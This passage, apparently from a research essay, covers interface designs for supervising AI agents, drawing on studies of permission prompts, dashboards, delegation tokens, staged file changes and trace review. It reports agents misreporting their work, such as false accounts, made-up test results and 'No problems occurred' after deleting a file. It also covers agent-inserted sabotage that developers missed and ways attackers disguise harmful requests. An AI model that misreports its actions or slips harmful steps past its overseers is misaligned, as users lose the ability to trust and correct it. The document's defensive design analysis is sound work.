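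This worry is reasonable but has less evidence behind it than the fatigue argument. Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues each tested people in a single session, so none could have detected a skill fading over months. A company could test this by giving some users automated review and others manual approval for half a year, then showing both groups the same planted harmful request and comparing how often each group approves harmful and legitimate requests.

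## Supervising several agents at once

A user who runs several agents must answer prompts from all of them. If each agent produced 20 prompts an hour, an invented rate, five agents would produce 100. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision with the consequence-based prompt took 33 seconds, so careful review would take 55 minutes of every hour. The real total would probably be higher, because a few very slow decisions raise the average above the median.

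*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, or 42 minutes an hour. Three agents would keep the user busy for 33 minutes an hour, which is below that level, but four would take 44 minutes.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a measure for this problem. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give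 the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one works. The 1 stands for the first robot.

An agent that asks the user 20 questions an hour has a three-minute cycle, with 147 seconds of work and 33 seconds of waiting for an answer. Its fan-out, the number of such agents one user can supervise, is 147/33 + 1, or about 5.5. By this formula, one user could supervise five agents, which would keep them busy for 55 minutes of each hour.

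If the prompt showed only a short description, the median decision would take 16 seconds and fan-out would rise to about 10. But users in the same experiment approved more than twice as many harmful requests with the short description as with the detailed prompt. Fan-out measures how quickly a person can get each machine working again, so a user who approved every request without reading it would have the highest fan-out.

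The formula also assumes identical machines that work independently. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the others. An agent that needs an answer after every 20 seconds of work would fail that check if the same person also supervised an agent whose prompts take 33 seconds to answer.

Interaction time probably grows with the number of robots a user supervises. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the first two parts to take longer as robots are added. Similarly, a user who turns from one agent's taxi booking to another's half-finished invoice check has to remember what the check was for before she can judge the second agent's request.

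Olsen and Wood found that people often didn't trust a robot to solve small problems, so they gave it shorter-term goals and had to instruct it again sooner. Similarly, a user who doesn't trust an agent may watch it closely, which takes time from the others even if the agent never asks her anything.

### When several agents ask at once

Fan-out assumes that requests arrive one at a time. A standard queueing model shows what happens to the same five agents when requests arrive at random and decision times vary. The times between requests and the decision times both follow exponential distributions. The 15 seconds for switching between agents is an invented figure.

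| | User busy per hour | Prompts answered per hour | Average time from request to answer | Agents stopped on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests never coincide | 55 min | 100 | 33 s | 0.9 |
| Requests arrive at random | 46 min | 83 | 70 s | 1.6 |
| Random arrival, plus 15 s to switch | 53 min | 66 | 124 s | 2.3 |

When requests arrive at random, the user is less busy, but only because the agents spend more time waiting and so ask less often. If switching time is included, nearly half of the agents are stopped at any moment.

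Cummings and Mitchell add such delays to the fan-out formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Their waiting time includes the time requests spend in a queue and the time before the operator notices them. To measure both, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. Unnoticed problems caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including these delays lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software assisting the operator. The same reductions would bring the five agents down to between one and three.

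This is only a rough guide, since the experiment had three people for each version of the software, and drones are unlike office agents. An unattended drone may fly into danger, while an agent waiting for permission does no harm with the action it has requested. For security decisions, the greater risk is that the user rushes through a long queue of requests.

A dashboard's suggestions can also distract its users. In the same experiment, one version of the interface highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. When the workload was high, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed their attention.

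### What alarm systems suggest about the number of prompts

Control room operators and hospital staff have dealt with too many alarms for decades. ANSI/ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems in process plants such as refineries, treats about six alarms an hour per operator as very likely acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. Under its targets, an operator should rarely get more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

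Together, the five agents would produce 100 prompts an hour. To stay within the limit of 12, each agent could send only about two an hour. If sandboxing reduced prompts by 84%, as Anthropic reported for Claude Code, the total would fall to 16 an hour, still four over the limit.

The standard reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that require a timely response, and plants reduce their alarms by removing those that need no response, duplicate others or constantly switch on and off. By the same test, the message "The agent has finished checking your links" belongs in a status display rather than among requests for permission, where users learn from it that most messages can wait.

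Hospitals show how large the problem can become. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days. They reviewed 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms and judged 88.8% of them false.

Better settings can remove many such alarms. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) reports that a unit at Boston Medical Center cut its audible alarms by 89%, mainly by changing the settings for heart-rate alarms that often cleared without anyone acting. Staff found no harm from missed heart-monitor alarms, but this was a before-and-after comparison on one unit, too small to rule out a rare and serious failure.

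Prompts from several agents can burden a person much as alarms do, but it is harder to decide which prompts to remove. Engineers can study a pump for years and learn which of its alarms mean nothing, but an attacker will try to make a harmful request resemble the ones that designers have learned to suppress. An attacker could even trigger dozens of requests in the hope that the user approves one to make them stop.

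If an operator ignores an alarm, the fault continues, but if a user ignores a permission prompt, the agent's action stays on hold. The limit of 12 alarms an hour is therefore a useful warning level for agent prompts, but it hasn't been tested as a limit on how many prompts a person can judge well.

### One queue for all agents

If every agent shows prompts in its own window, the user has to search for the most important one. A shared queue puts all the open requests in one list. For the owner of a small business, it might look like this:

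| Request | Who asks, and for which task | Deadline | Work that continues meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,840 to a supplier you have never paid | Invoice agent, for "Pay the October bills" | 5 p.m. today | Matching the other invoices |
| Email the signed contract to a client | Inbox agent, for "Answer this week's mail" | None | Drafting other replies |
| Publish new prices on your website | Website agent, for "Update the price list" | Friday | Checking for broken links |

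Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways to choose which robot gets the user's attention next. Software can present the robots in turn, which spares the user the choice but may leave an urgent problem waiting. The user can choose from an overview, which usually gives better choices but takes more effort as the number of robots grows. Software can also rank the robots by need, which takes the user almost no effort but can be worse than taking turns if the ranking is bad. In their example, security cameras ranked by movement would show a guard nothing but waving trees in a windstorm.

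Ranking by consequence and deadline suits permission requests, as long as the host application does the ranking. If agents could mark their own requests as urgent, a fraudulent email demanding payment "within ten minutes" would push the payment request of an agent that had read it to the top of the queue. The application should rank by a deadline only if it comes from a source the application can check, such as the user's calendar, and should label any other deadline as unverified. If a deadline passes without an answer, the action should not run.

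Each request should also show the reason for its position, for example "First because the payment is due at 5 p.m." Olsen and Goodrich warn that when software selects a task automatically, people may find it harder to orient themselves because they don't know why it chose that task.

The owner needs the label in the second column because the same action can be right for one agent and wrong for another. They would expect the invoice agent to pay a supplier, but should be suspicious if the website agent asked to. The host application should assign these names itself, so that an agent influenced by an attacker can't pose as the invoice agent.

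While a request is pending, the agent that made it can continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer. This reduces the pressure on the user to answer quickly.

When an agent makes a request that the owner has already refused another agent, the prompt should also show the earlier refusal. Suppose the owner refuses to let the inbox agent send a client list to a marketing firm, and the website agent later asks to send the same list to the same firm for its own task. If the application treats this as a new request, the owner may approve what she has already refused, so the prompt should include the line "You refused this for the inbox agent at 10:15."

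### Grouping identical requests

Grouping prompts can save a lot of time. If the 100 hourly prompts formed 20 groups of five and each group took 33 seconds to review, the user would need 11 minutes instead of 55. But each mistaken approval would then allow five actions, and a larger group would probably take longer to check properly.

Grouping requests is safest when they are identical, as when three coding agents ask to install the same version of the same package from the same source in equivalent sandboxes. The user then has only one question to answer. Twelve emails with the same text are not identical requests, because one may go to the wrong person. If the user opens three of the 12 at random, she has only a 25% chance of seeing that one.

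The application can group similar requests and ask about any exception separately. For example, it could show "Send to 11 clients in your contacts" as one request and "Send to an address you have never used" as another. Approving a group should cover only the actions listed at that moment. If the application could add requests to the group later, the approval would become a standing rule that the user never chose.

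### What people miss when they watch several agents

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers and researchers in the authors' own organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at a time.

Ten of the 14 people arranged their screens to see every session at a glance. Some split one screen between two to four agents, while others kept one session large and the rest in side panels. Two watched for the spinning symbol in a terminal tab to stop. The remaining four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. With both arrangements, people often missed updates when they turned away from a session.

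Participants most often stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but they were also the signals participants missed most often. One participant described returning to a session and finding it "stuck there", and another could no longer remember what they had asked an agent to do.

The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that helps plan the work, records each session and shows the agents' status on a dashboard. Each task has a card that is blue while the agent works, green when the agent reports that it has finished and yellow when it needs attention. The yellow card also shows the agent's question and a button that opens the session where the user can answer.

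To test ParallelPilot, sixteen other people worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with an ordinary coding assistant. They had 20 minutes to complete six tasks in each project.

| Measure (averages) | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
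| Noticed when agents finished or needed attention (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Own interventions redirected the agent successfully (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The tool increased the rate of completed tasks by 63%, and people said they noticed much more often when an agent needed them. The measures in the last two rows did not change significantly, but a study of 16 people is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

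These results support using a status dashboard to find the agent that needs an answer, but not to decide what to answer. Nine of the 16 participants found the agents' work equally easy to verify with and without ParallelPilot, four found it easier with the tool, and three found it easier without it. One participant reported "a tendency to just keep going forward" and said the tool made close inspection less likely.

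Long and colleagues neither measured permission decisions nor required anyone to review code. They compared ordinary tools with the whole package, including a training video, so the experiment can't show how much the dashboard contributed. The task limit may also have hidden part of the benefit, since 14 of the 16 participants completed every task with ParallelPilot.

Dashboards can cover far more work than three sessions. In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a display that fits 36 projects on a laptop screen, with one row for each project and a purple mark for pending decisions. In one of their own workspaces, ten of the 36 projects were blocked or waiting for a decision. A user can click a counter to see only those projects, then answer in the agent's own chat.

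To update a project's progress, an agent submits a receipt that lists the result and the files that support it. The software accepts the receipt only if the task is on the project's checklist and the files exist and match their recorded fingerprints. If a file changes later, the software flags the project. An agent therefore can't raise its progress just by claiming to have done the work, though an unchanged file can still contain bad work.

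Permission status can be more reliable because the host application holds the pending action, which directly shows that the agent is waiting. The application should set the "waiting for you" mark itself instead of relying on the agent or on a model that reads the agent's output.

About 30 members of Ye and colleagues' lab use Project Progress Desk, which shows that people can work with such a display but not that it improves their decisions. The researchers have planned a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table but have not yet run it.

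None of these studies measured how many harmful and legitimate requests people approve when several agents ask at once. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code. The experiment suggests that directing people to the right place isn't enough, but it doesn't show how the number of agents affects their judgement.

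In a direct test, researchers could give people the same set of requests from either one agent or five, and show the five agents' requests in separate windows or in a shared queue. They could then compare approval rates and how well people remember which agent made each request.

### When one agent hands work to another

Agents also pass work to each other, which raises the question of whose permission the second agent uses. For example, if the traveller's agent asks a separate booking agent to arrange the ride, the booking agent has to show the ride company that it is allowed to pay.

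Programs usually do this with an access token, a piece of data that shows a service what its holder may do. OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing these tokens, lets people connect a program to an account without giving the program their password. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can exchange one token for another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation.

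With impersonation, the booking agent has the traveller's rights within set limits, and the ride company can't tell the agent from the traveller. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can identify both of them. Delegation is better for supervising agents because the traveller can later see whether she or the booking agent made a payment.

The new token can carry fewer rights than the old one, but the standard doesn't require this. It should carry fewer, because the booking agent needs only part of what the travel agent may do, and every agent in the chain may read text from strangers. A simple rule is that the second agent gets only the rights that meet all three conditions:

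Rights for the handed-over task = rights of the first agent ∩ rights of the second agent ∩ rights the task needs

The symbol ∩ means "in common with". Without the first condition, an agent that isn't allowed to read invoices could ask the invoice agent to read them for it. Security engineers would call the invoice agent a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority at someone else's request.

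Token requests can easily be too broad. According to Jones and colleagues, a request that lists several rights and several services covers each of those rights at each of those services. If the travel agent requests "read" and "send" for both the calendar and the email service, it asks for all four combinations, although it may need only to read the calendar and send email.

*RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), the standard for Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program describe the exact permission it wants instead of naming a broad right such as "payments". One example in the standard is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. An interface could turn the same details into a sentence for the user, so that the prompt matches the enforced limit.

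Spending limits can still add up across agents. If the travel agent may spend $70 and passes a $70 limit to each of two booking agents, those two could spend $140 together. The application has to deduct every payment from one shared budget or divide the $70 between them.

Stopping the first agent may not stop the second. Jones and colleagues note that exchanging a token does not closely link the new token to the old one, so cancelling the old one cancels the new one only if the system is set up to do so. A user who presses "Stop" should see which other agents still have access. Short expiry times also help; in the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

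Systems do not yet have a consistent way to record who acts for whom. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), one person's draft rather than an adopted standard, argues that existing standards leave gaps that companies fill with their own conventions. It proposes that tokens separately identify the application registered with the service, the person who gave permission and the agent that is acting.

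The user needs to see the facts in the tokens but not the tokens themselves. For the ride, the prompt could read: "The booking agent wants to pay $62 to City Cars. It is working for your travel agent on your request 'Get me to the airport'. Limit: one payment of up to $70, until Friday." If the chain has more agents, the prompt can show the user's original request and the agent that will act, and put the rest behind a link.

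### Two permitted agents and a forbidden result

Even if every agent stays within its own permissions, several agents together can violate the user's instructions. Suppose a business owner tells her payroll agent to keep salaries private. The payroll agent is allowed to read the salary file and write to a private team folder. A website agent is allowed to read that folder and publish pages on the public website.

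| Step | Action | Permitted? | Who can see the salaries afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payroll agent reads the salary file | Yes | The payroll agent |
| 2 | It writes a staffing summary, with salaries, to the team folder | Yes | Everyone with access to the folder |
| 3 | The website agent reads the summary for a "Meet the team" page | Yes | The same people and agents |
| 4 | It publishes the page with the salaries | Yes | Anyone on the internet |

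Narrower tokens would not prevent this, because the website agent needs to read the folder and publish pages to do its job. The prompt "Publish the 'Meet the team' page?" would not help much either, because the payroll agent copied the salaries in its own session and the owner gave her restriction only to that agent.

The host application therefore has to store the restriction in one place for all agents and record where each file's contents came from, even when a different agent uses the file. Before step 4, it could ask: "Publish salaries on your public website? The payroll agent copied them into the team folder at 10:12. You wrote: 'Keep salaries private.'" If the record clearly shows that the page contains salaries, the application can block publication without asking.

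The application could also intervene at step 2, since a shared folder may already expose the salaries to colleagues. Step 2 breaks the owner's rule if by "private" she meant that only the management team may see the salaries, but if she meant that anyone in the company may, only step 4 does. The application could ask her which she means when she first sets the restriction.

This approach works only if the application can trace the data. Agents can pass information in messages as well as files, so messages need the same record of origin as files. If the two agents run on different companies' systems, each company may see only part of the data's path. The application should then show the owner that it can't trace the page's contents and that she needs to check the page before it goes online.

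## Showing what agents have done, and undoing it

An undo button lets an agent move invoices without asking first. Applications can handle riskier actions the same way by making them reversible and showing the user the result. In the airport errand, the agent wanted to run a script that renames 200 photos. The traveller would have to read the code to approve it in advance. If the application runs the script on copies, it can show her "197 photos renamed, 3 overwritten" and let her keep or discard the result.

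Designs that show the work afterwards differ in how much they let her take back.

| Design | What the user can still prevent or reverse | What she can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Live view with a stop button | Steps the agent has not taken yet | Whatever it finished before she pressed the button |
| Trace or short summary | Nothing directly, though it shows her what to repair | Everything that has already happened |
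| Staged changes, which stay separate from her files until she accepts them | Edits, deletions and renames | A secret the agent has read, and anything it has sent |
| Delayed sending | A message or payment that is still waiting | A message that someone has received |
| Restoring an earlier state | Files and settings that the saved state covers | Emails, payments and disclosures |

### Accidents with files

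*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from problem reports on GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities. They cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. They classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses not shown to cause harm.

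User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information for a sound decision (six reports involve both). For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, but the reports can't show that automatic approval makes accidents more likely. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, which is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start in a mode that bypasses prompts, about a quarter. People are also more likely to write a public post about a wiped drive than about a prompt they refused in time.

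The reports are better evidence of how badly accidents can end. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% was easy to repair. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but on the command line "~" means the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the whole directory. A user could easily have missed the mistake in the command, but a preview listing every file in the home directory would have made it hard to miss.

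Git can't undo all such damage, though programmers often count on it to. It saves only the files the user has added to it, which usually don't include passwords or large data files. It also doesn't save anything outside the project folder, where 42% of the reported harm occurred. And the agent can delete Git's history, which is kept in an ordinary folder.

### Holding changes back until the user accepts them

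Zhong and colleagues propose moving protection into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Their "agent-native filesystem", YoloFS, works like this:

1. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The original stays untouched.
2. YoloFS adds each change to a journal.
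3. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. The journal keeps the abandoned steps, so the user can still see what went wrong.
4. If a command tries to open a file that needs the user's permission, the command waits for her answer. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses.
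5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

The fourth step is necessary because reading a secret can't be undone. Suppose a programmer's agent runs `cargo build`, a routine command that builds a program, and a malicious package in the project tries to read the key she uses to log in to other computers. An ordinary prompt would show only the build command, but YoloFS prompts her about access to the key.

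The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine-sounding command had hidden destructive effects. In eight tasks, the agent noticed the damage in the list of changes and restored the earlier snapshot. Without YoloFS, the same agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other.

The agent accepted the damage in the remaining three tasks. In one, a script copied a program's source files to a new folder and deleted the originals, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The changes were still waiting for review, so a user could have rejected them, but no users took part, so nobody knows whether they would have. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted folder would be harder to spot among hundreds of changed files. A single review at the end can tire the user if it lists everything the agent did in an afternoon.

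In 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, the same as for Codex with its sandbox. A program approved every prompt, so the test measured how often users would have to answer but not how well they would decide.

Most of the reduction in questions came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS asked none and ordinary Claude Code asked 0.8 per task. Because YoloFS didn't ask there, the agent could read a password file inside the project unless the user had set a rule against it. A product could look for such files at the start and offer to protect them.

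A user who undoes an agent's changes by restoring a snapshot of the whole disk from this morning may also lose the letter she wrote at noon. YoloFS avoids this by keeping the agent's changes separate from everything else. Restoring only the files may also confuse the agent, because its conversation still describes the later state. The application should therefore restore the conversation too, or tell the agent which files it has restored.

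### Actions that leave the computer

YoloFS holds back only changes to files. An email, a payment or a deletion in a database on another machine would still take effect immediately.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for an interface to ask the user about each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's service for developers and classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 calls a day would trigger about one prompt a day. But nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that answers email would take irreversible actions far more often. The estimate also relies on Claude's classifications of the calls, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data.

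The 0.8% figure is compatible with the 40% rate of permanent harm in the public reports because Anthropic counted all kinds of actions, most of which went as intended, while Zhong and colleagues counted cases in which something had already gone wrong.

Delayed sending gives the user time to cancel some outgoing actions. The application could hold the agent's reply to the colleague in an outbox for ten minutes, with a "Cancel" button that stops it from being sent. A fixed delay does little for a user who is away from her screen, so the application could instead hold routine replies until she next opens her inbox. That would not suit a message such as "I'm running late".

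The agent also needs to know that the message is still waiting to be sent. Otherwise it may tell the user that the colleague has agreed to a new meeting time, or cancel the old meeting, before the colleague has read the message.

Once an action has left the computer, the user can often reduce the harm but not restore the earlier state:

| What happened | What she can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
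| The agent disclosed a password | Change the password, so that the old one stops working | Anything that someone copied in the meantime |
| The agent disclosed a medical record | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge |
| The agent made a payment | Cancel it or ask for a refund | A possible fee, and a decision by the seller or the bank |
| The recipient read a message | Send a correction | The original message and its effects |

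A button labelled "Undo" would mislead her in all four cases. A label such as "Request a refund" or "Change this password" would show her what she can still do.

### Watching the agent work

A live view shows the agent's screen or its current step. The user can intervene before a mistake is complete, but only if she is watching at that moment and recognises the problem.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) studied how well people supervise an agent on manipulative websites. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into a choice they might not want, such as a preselected box that agrees to data sharing. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. In sessions of about an hour, 22 people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight others by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They could skip a task if they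 disagreed with the agent, and letting the recording continue counted as approval.

The published table shows that people avoided the dark pattern more often as supervisors in ten tasks (14 according to the text), equally often in four and less often in two. With the preselected box, for example, the share who avoided it rose from 33% to 80%. Only about 11 people did each task in each role, so the individual percentages are rough.

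Some of this improvement came from the agent, not its supervisors. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns, so a supervisor could succeed in those tasks without doing anything. It had stopped to ask the user about the other five. In those tasks, 25% to 82% of supervisors avoided the dark pattern, compared with 20% to 45% of people working alone. The agent's questions may have helped, but many people still gave the wrong answer.

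Supervising also narrowed people's attention to the item the agent had chosen, so they overlooked the rest of the page. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did themselves, a small difference for a study of this size.

The screen was split between the agent's written plan and its actions, and eight people said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed rapid changes. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice. A live view could reduce this effort by pausing at a choice and showing the alternatives, for example "Chose the $14 bags. Two other sizes were available."

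A stop button should make the host application refuse all further tool calls, including calls from any agent that has been given part of the work. Summer Yue's typed message "STOP OPENCLAW" did not have this effect. Stopping can leave a job half done, so the application should then show what the agent has finished and what is incomplete, such as "90 of 200 photos renamed", and offer to restore the starting state.

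### What interruptions can't prove

Experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt agents more often. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted around 9%. A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

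Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users watch for problems instead of approving each action. The news site The Decoder gave less weight to the four-point rise and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Interruptions may have risen because more actions are approved automatically, not because users watch more closely. Someone who approves each action can refuse the next one at the prompt, while someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Suppose people interrupt 21% of turns when approval is automatic and 1% when it is manual. If the share of turns with automatic approval grew from 20% to 40%, interruptions would rise from 5% to 9% even if nobody paid closer attention. The 21% and 1% are invented, but Anthropic's published figures don't rule them out.

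People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they had enough help to continue on their own. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic did not count how many did.

The study also compared people with different amounts of experience, and those who reached 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start. The figures date from before auto mode became Claude Code's default.

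A better test of oversight would be to plant harmful steps in the agent's work, much like planted test prompts, and compare how often users interrupt those steps with how often they interrupt harmless ones.

### Reading the trace afterwards

Someone who returns to a finished task can read the agent's trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for a web-browsing agent that shows a live view, screenshots, each action and summaries of groups of actions.

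In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once, one of which was to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong result. In six cases the agent could not find the children's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

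The second study compared three hand-made summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake such as reading the wrong price.

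For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the relevant text and screenshots in the trace. Each person judged four results with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the results were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
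| Wrong results accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Correct results rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when rightly accepting a result (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when wrongly accepting a result (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People recognised wrong results faster with the checklist, though the 95% interval for this effect includes zero. They did not recognise more wrong results; the two additional correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting results that were right.

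The checklist's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure when they wrongly accepted a result than when they rightly accepted one, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the checklist, they were about equally sure in both cases. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to this. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's trace, so any requirement wrongly listed as met in the trace also got a check mark.

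Better displays can still save time when the user knows what she is looking for. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested their own interface on eight people. It has a timeline, views of the commands and files, and a feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls. With it, people answered questions about a trace in 90 seconds on average and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. A single score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

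The AgentGUI study had eight participants from a similar background, too few for a precise estimate. They answered questions about particular facts, such as how the agent had spent its time or what files it had produced, and received guidance on where to find them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had to discover for themselves whether anything was wrong. The tool may help a user search quickly if she already suspects that her agent emailed the wrong person, but the AgentGUI study doesn't show that it would make her suspicious.

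### A record the agent doesn't write

In the first Magentic-UI study, one person asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Agents' accounts are especially unreliable after an accident. Among the public file-misuse reports that describe the agent's reaction, Zhong and colleagues found that 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 11% gave a false account, such as made-up test results, and only 21% acknowledged the harm. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. A summary based on such accounts would omit the harm, which is what the user most needs to see.

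The record should therefore come from the software that carries out the actions, as in the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It should include results as well as attempts. A record of only three clicks on "Add to cart" would have contained the same error as the log, so the application had to check what was in the cart afterwards. YoloFS does the equivalent for files by recording what changed on the disk, whatever command the agent used.

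A complete record is too long to read, so the user still needs a summary. Each line of the summary should link to the events behind it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build these links. Ordinary code divides the record into small units, such as one tool call with its result, and gives each an identifier. The code then groups the units by task and by request, action and response. A language model reads the groups, picks out decisions that the user should check and cites the units that support each finding.

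The researchers tested this on 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. They gave eight models only the part of each session before the objection. Seven of the eight identified the disputed decision better with the grouped evidence than with the raw trace, but the best score was about 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark did not measure whether people make better decisions with these summaries.

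Links let the user check what a summary includes, but they don't reveal what it leaves out. The application can guard against omissions by comparing the summary with the full record and adding any irreversible action that is missing. For the airport errand, the result might look like this:

| Summary | Source | What the traveller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Car booked for $62 | Ride company's confirmation | Cancel, for a fee |
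| Reply to your colleague waits until 10:50 | Outbox | Read, change or cancel |
| 197 photos renamed, 3 overwritten | Filesystem journal | Restore the originals |
| 12 invoices moved | Filesystem journal | Undo |
| "I assumed you have no luggage" | Agent's own account | Correct it and check the booking |

The agent writes the last line because no system event records an assumption. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies valued such lines, since a wrong assumption about luggage or a missing price can ruin a task the agent otherwise did correctly. The label tells the traveller that nobody has checked whether the agent listed all its assumptions.
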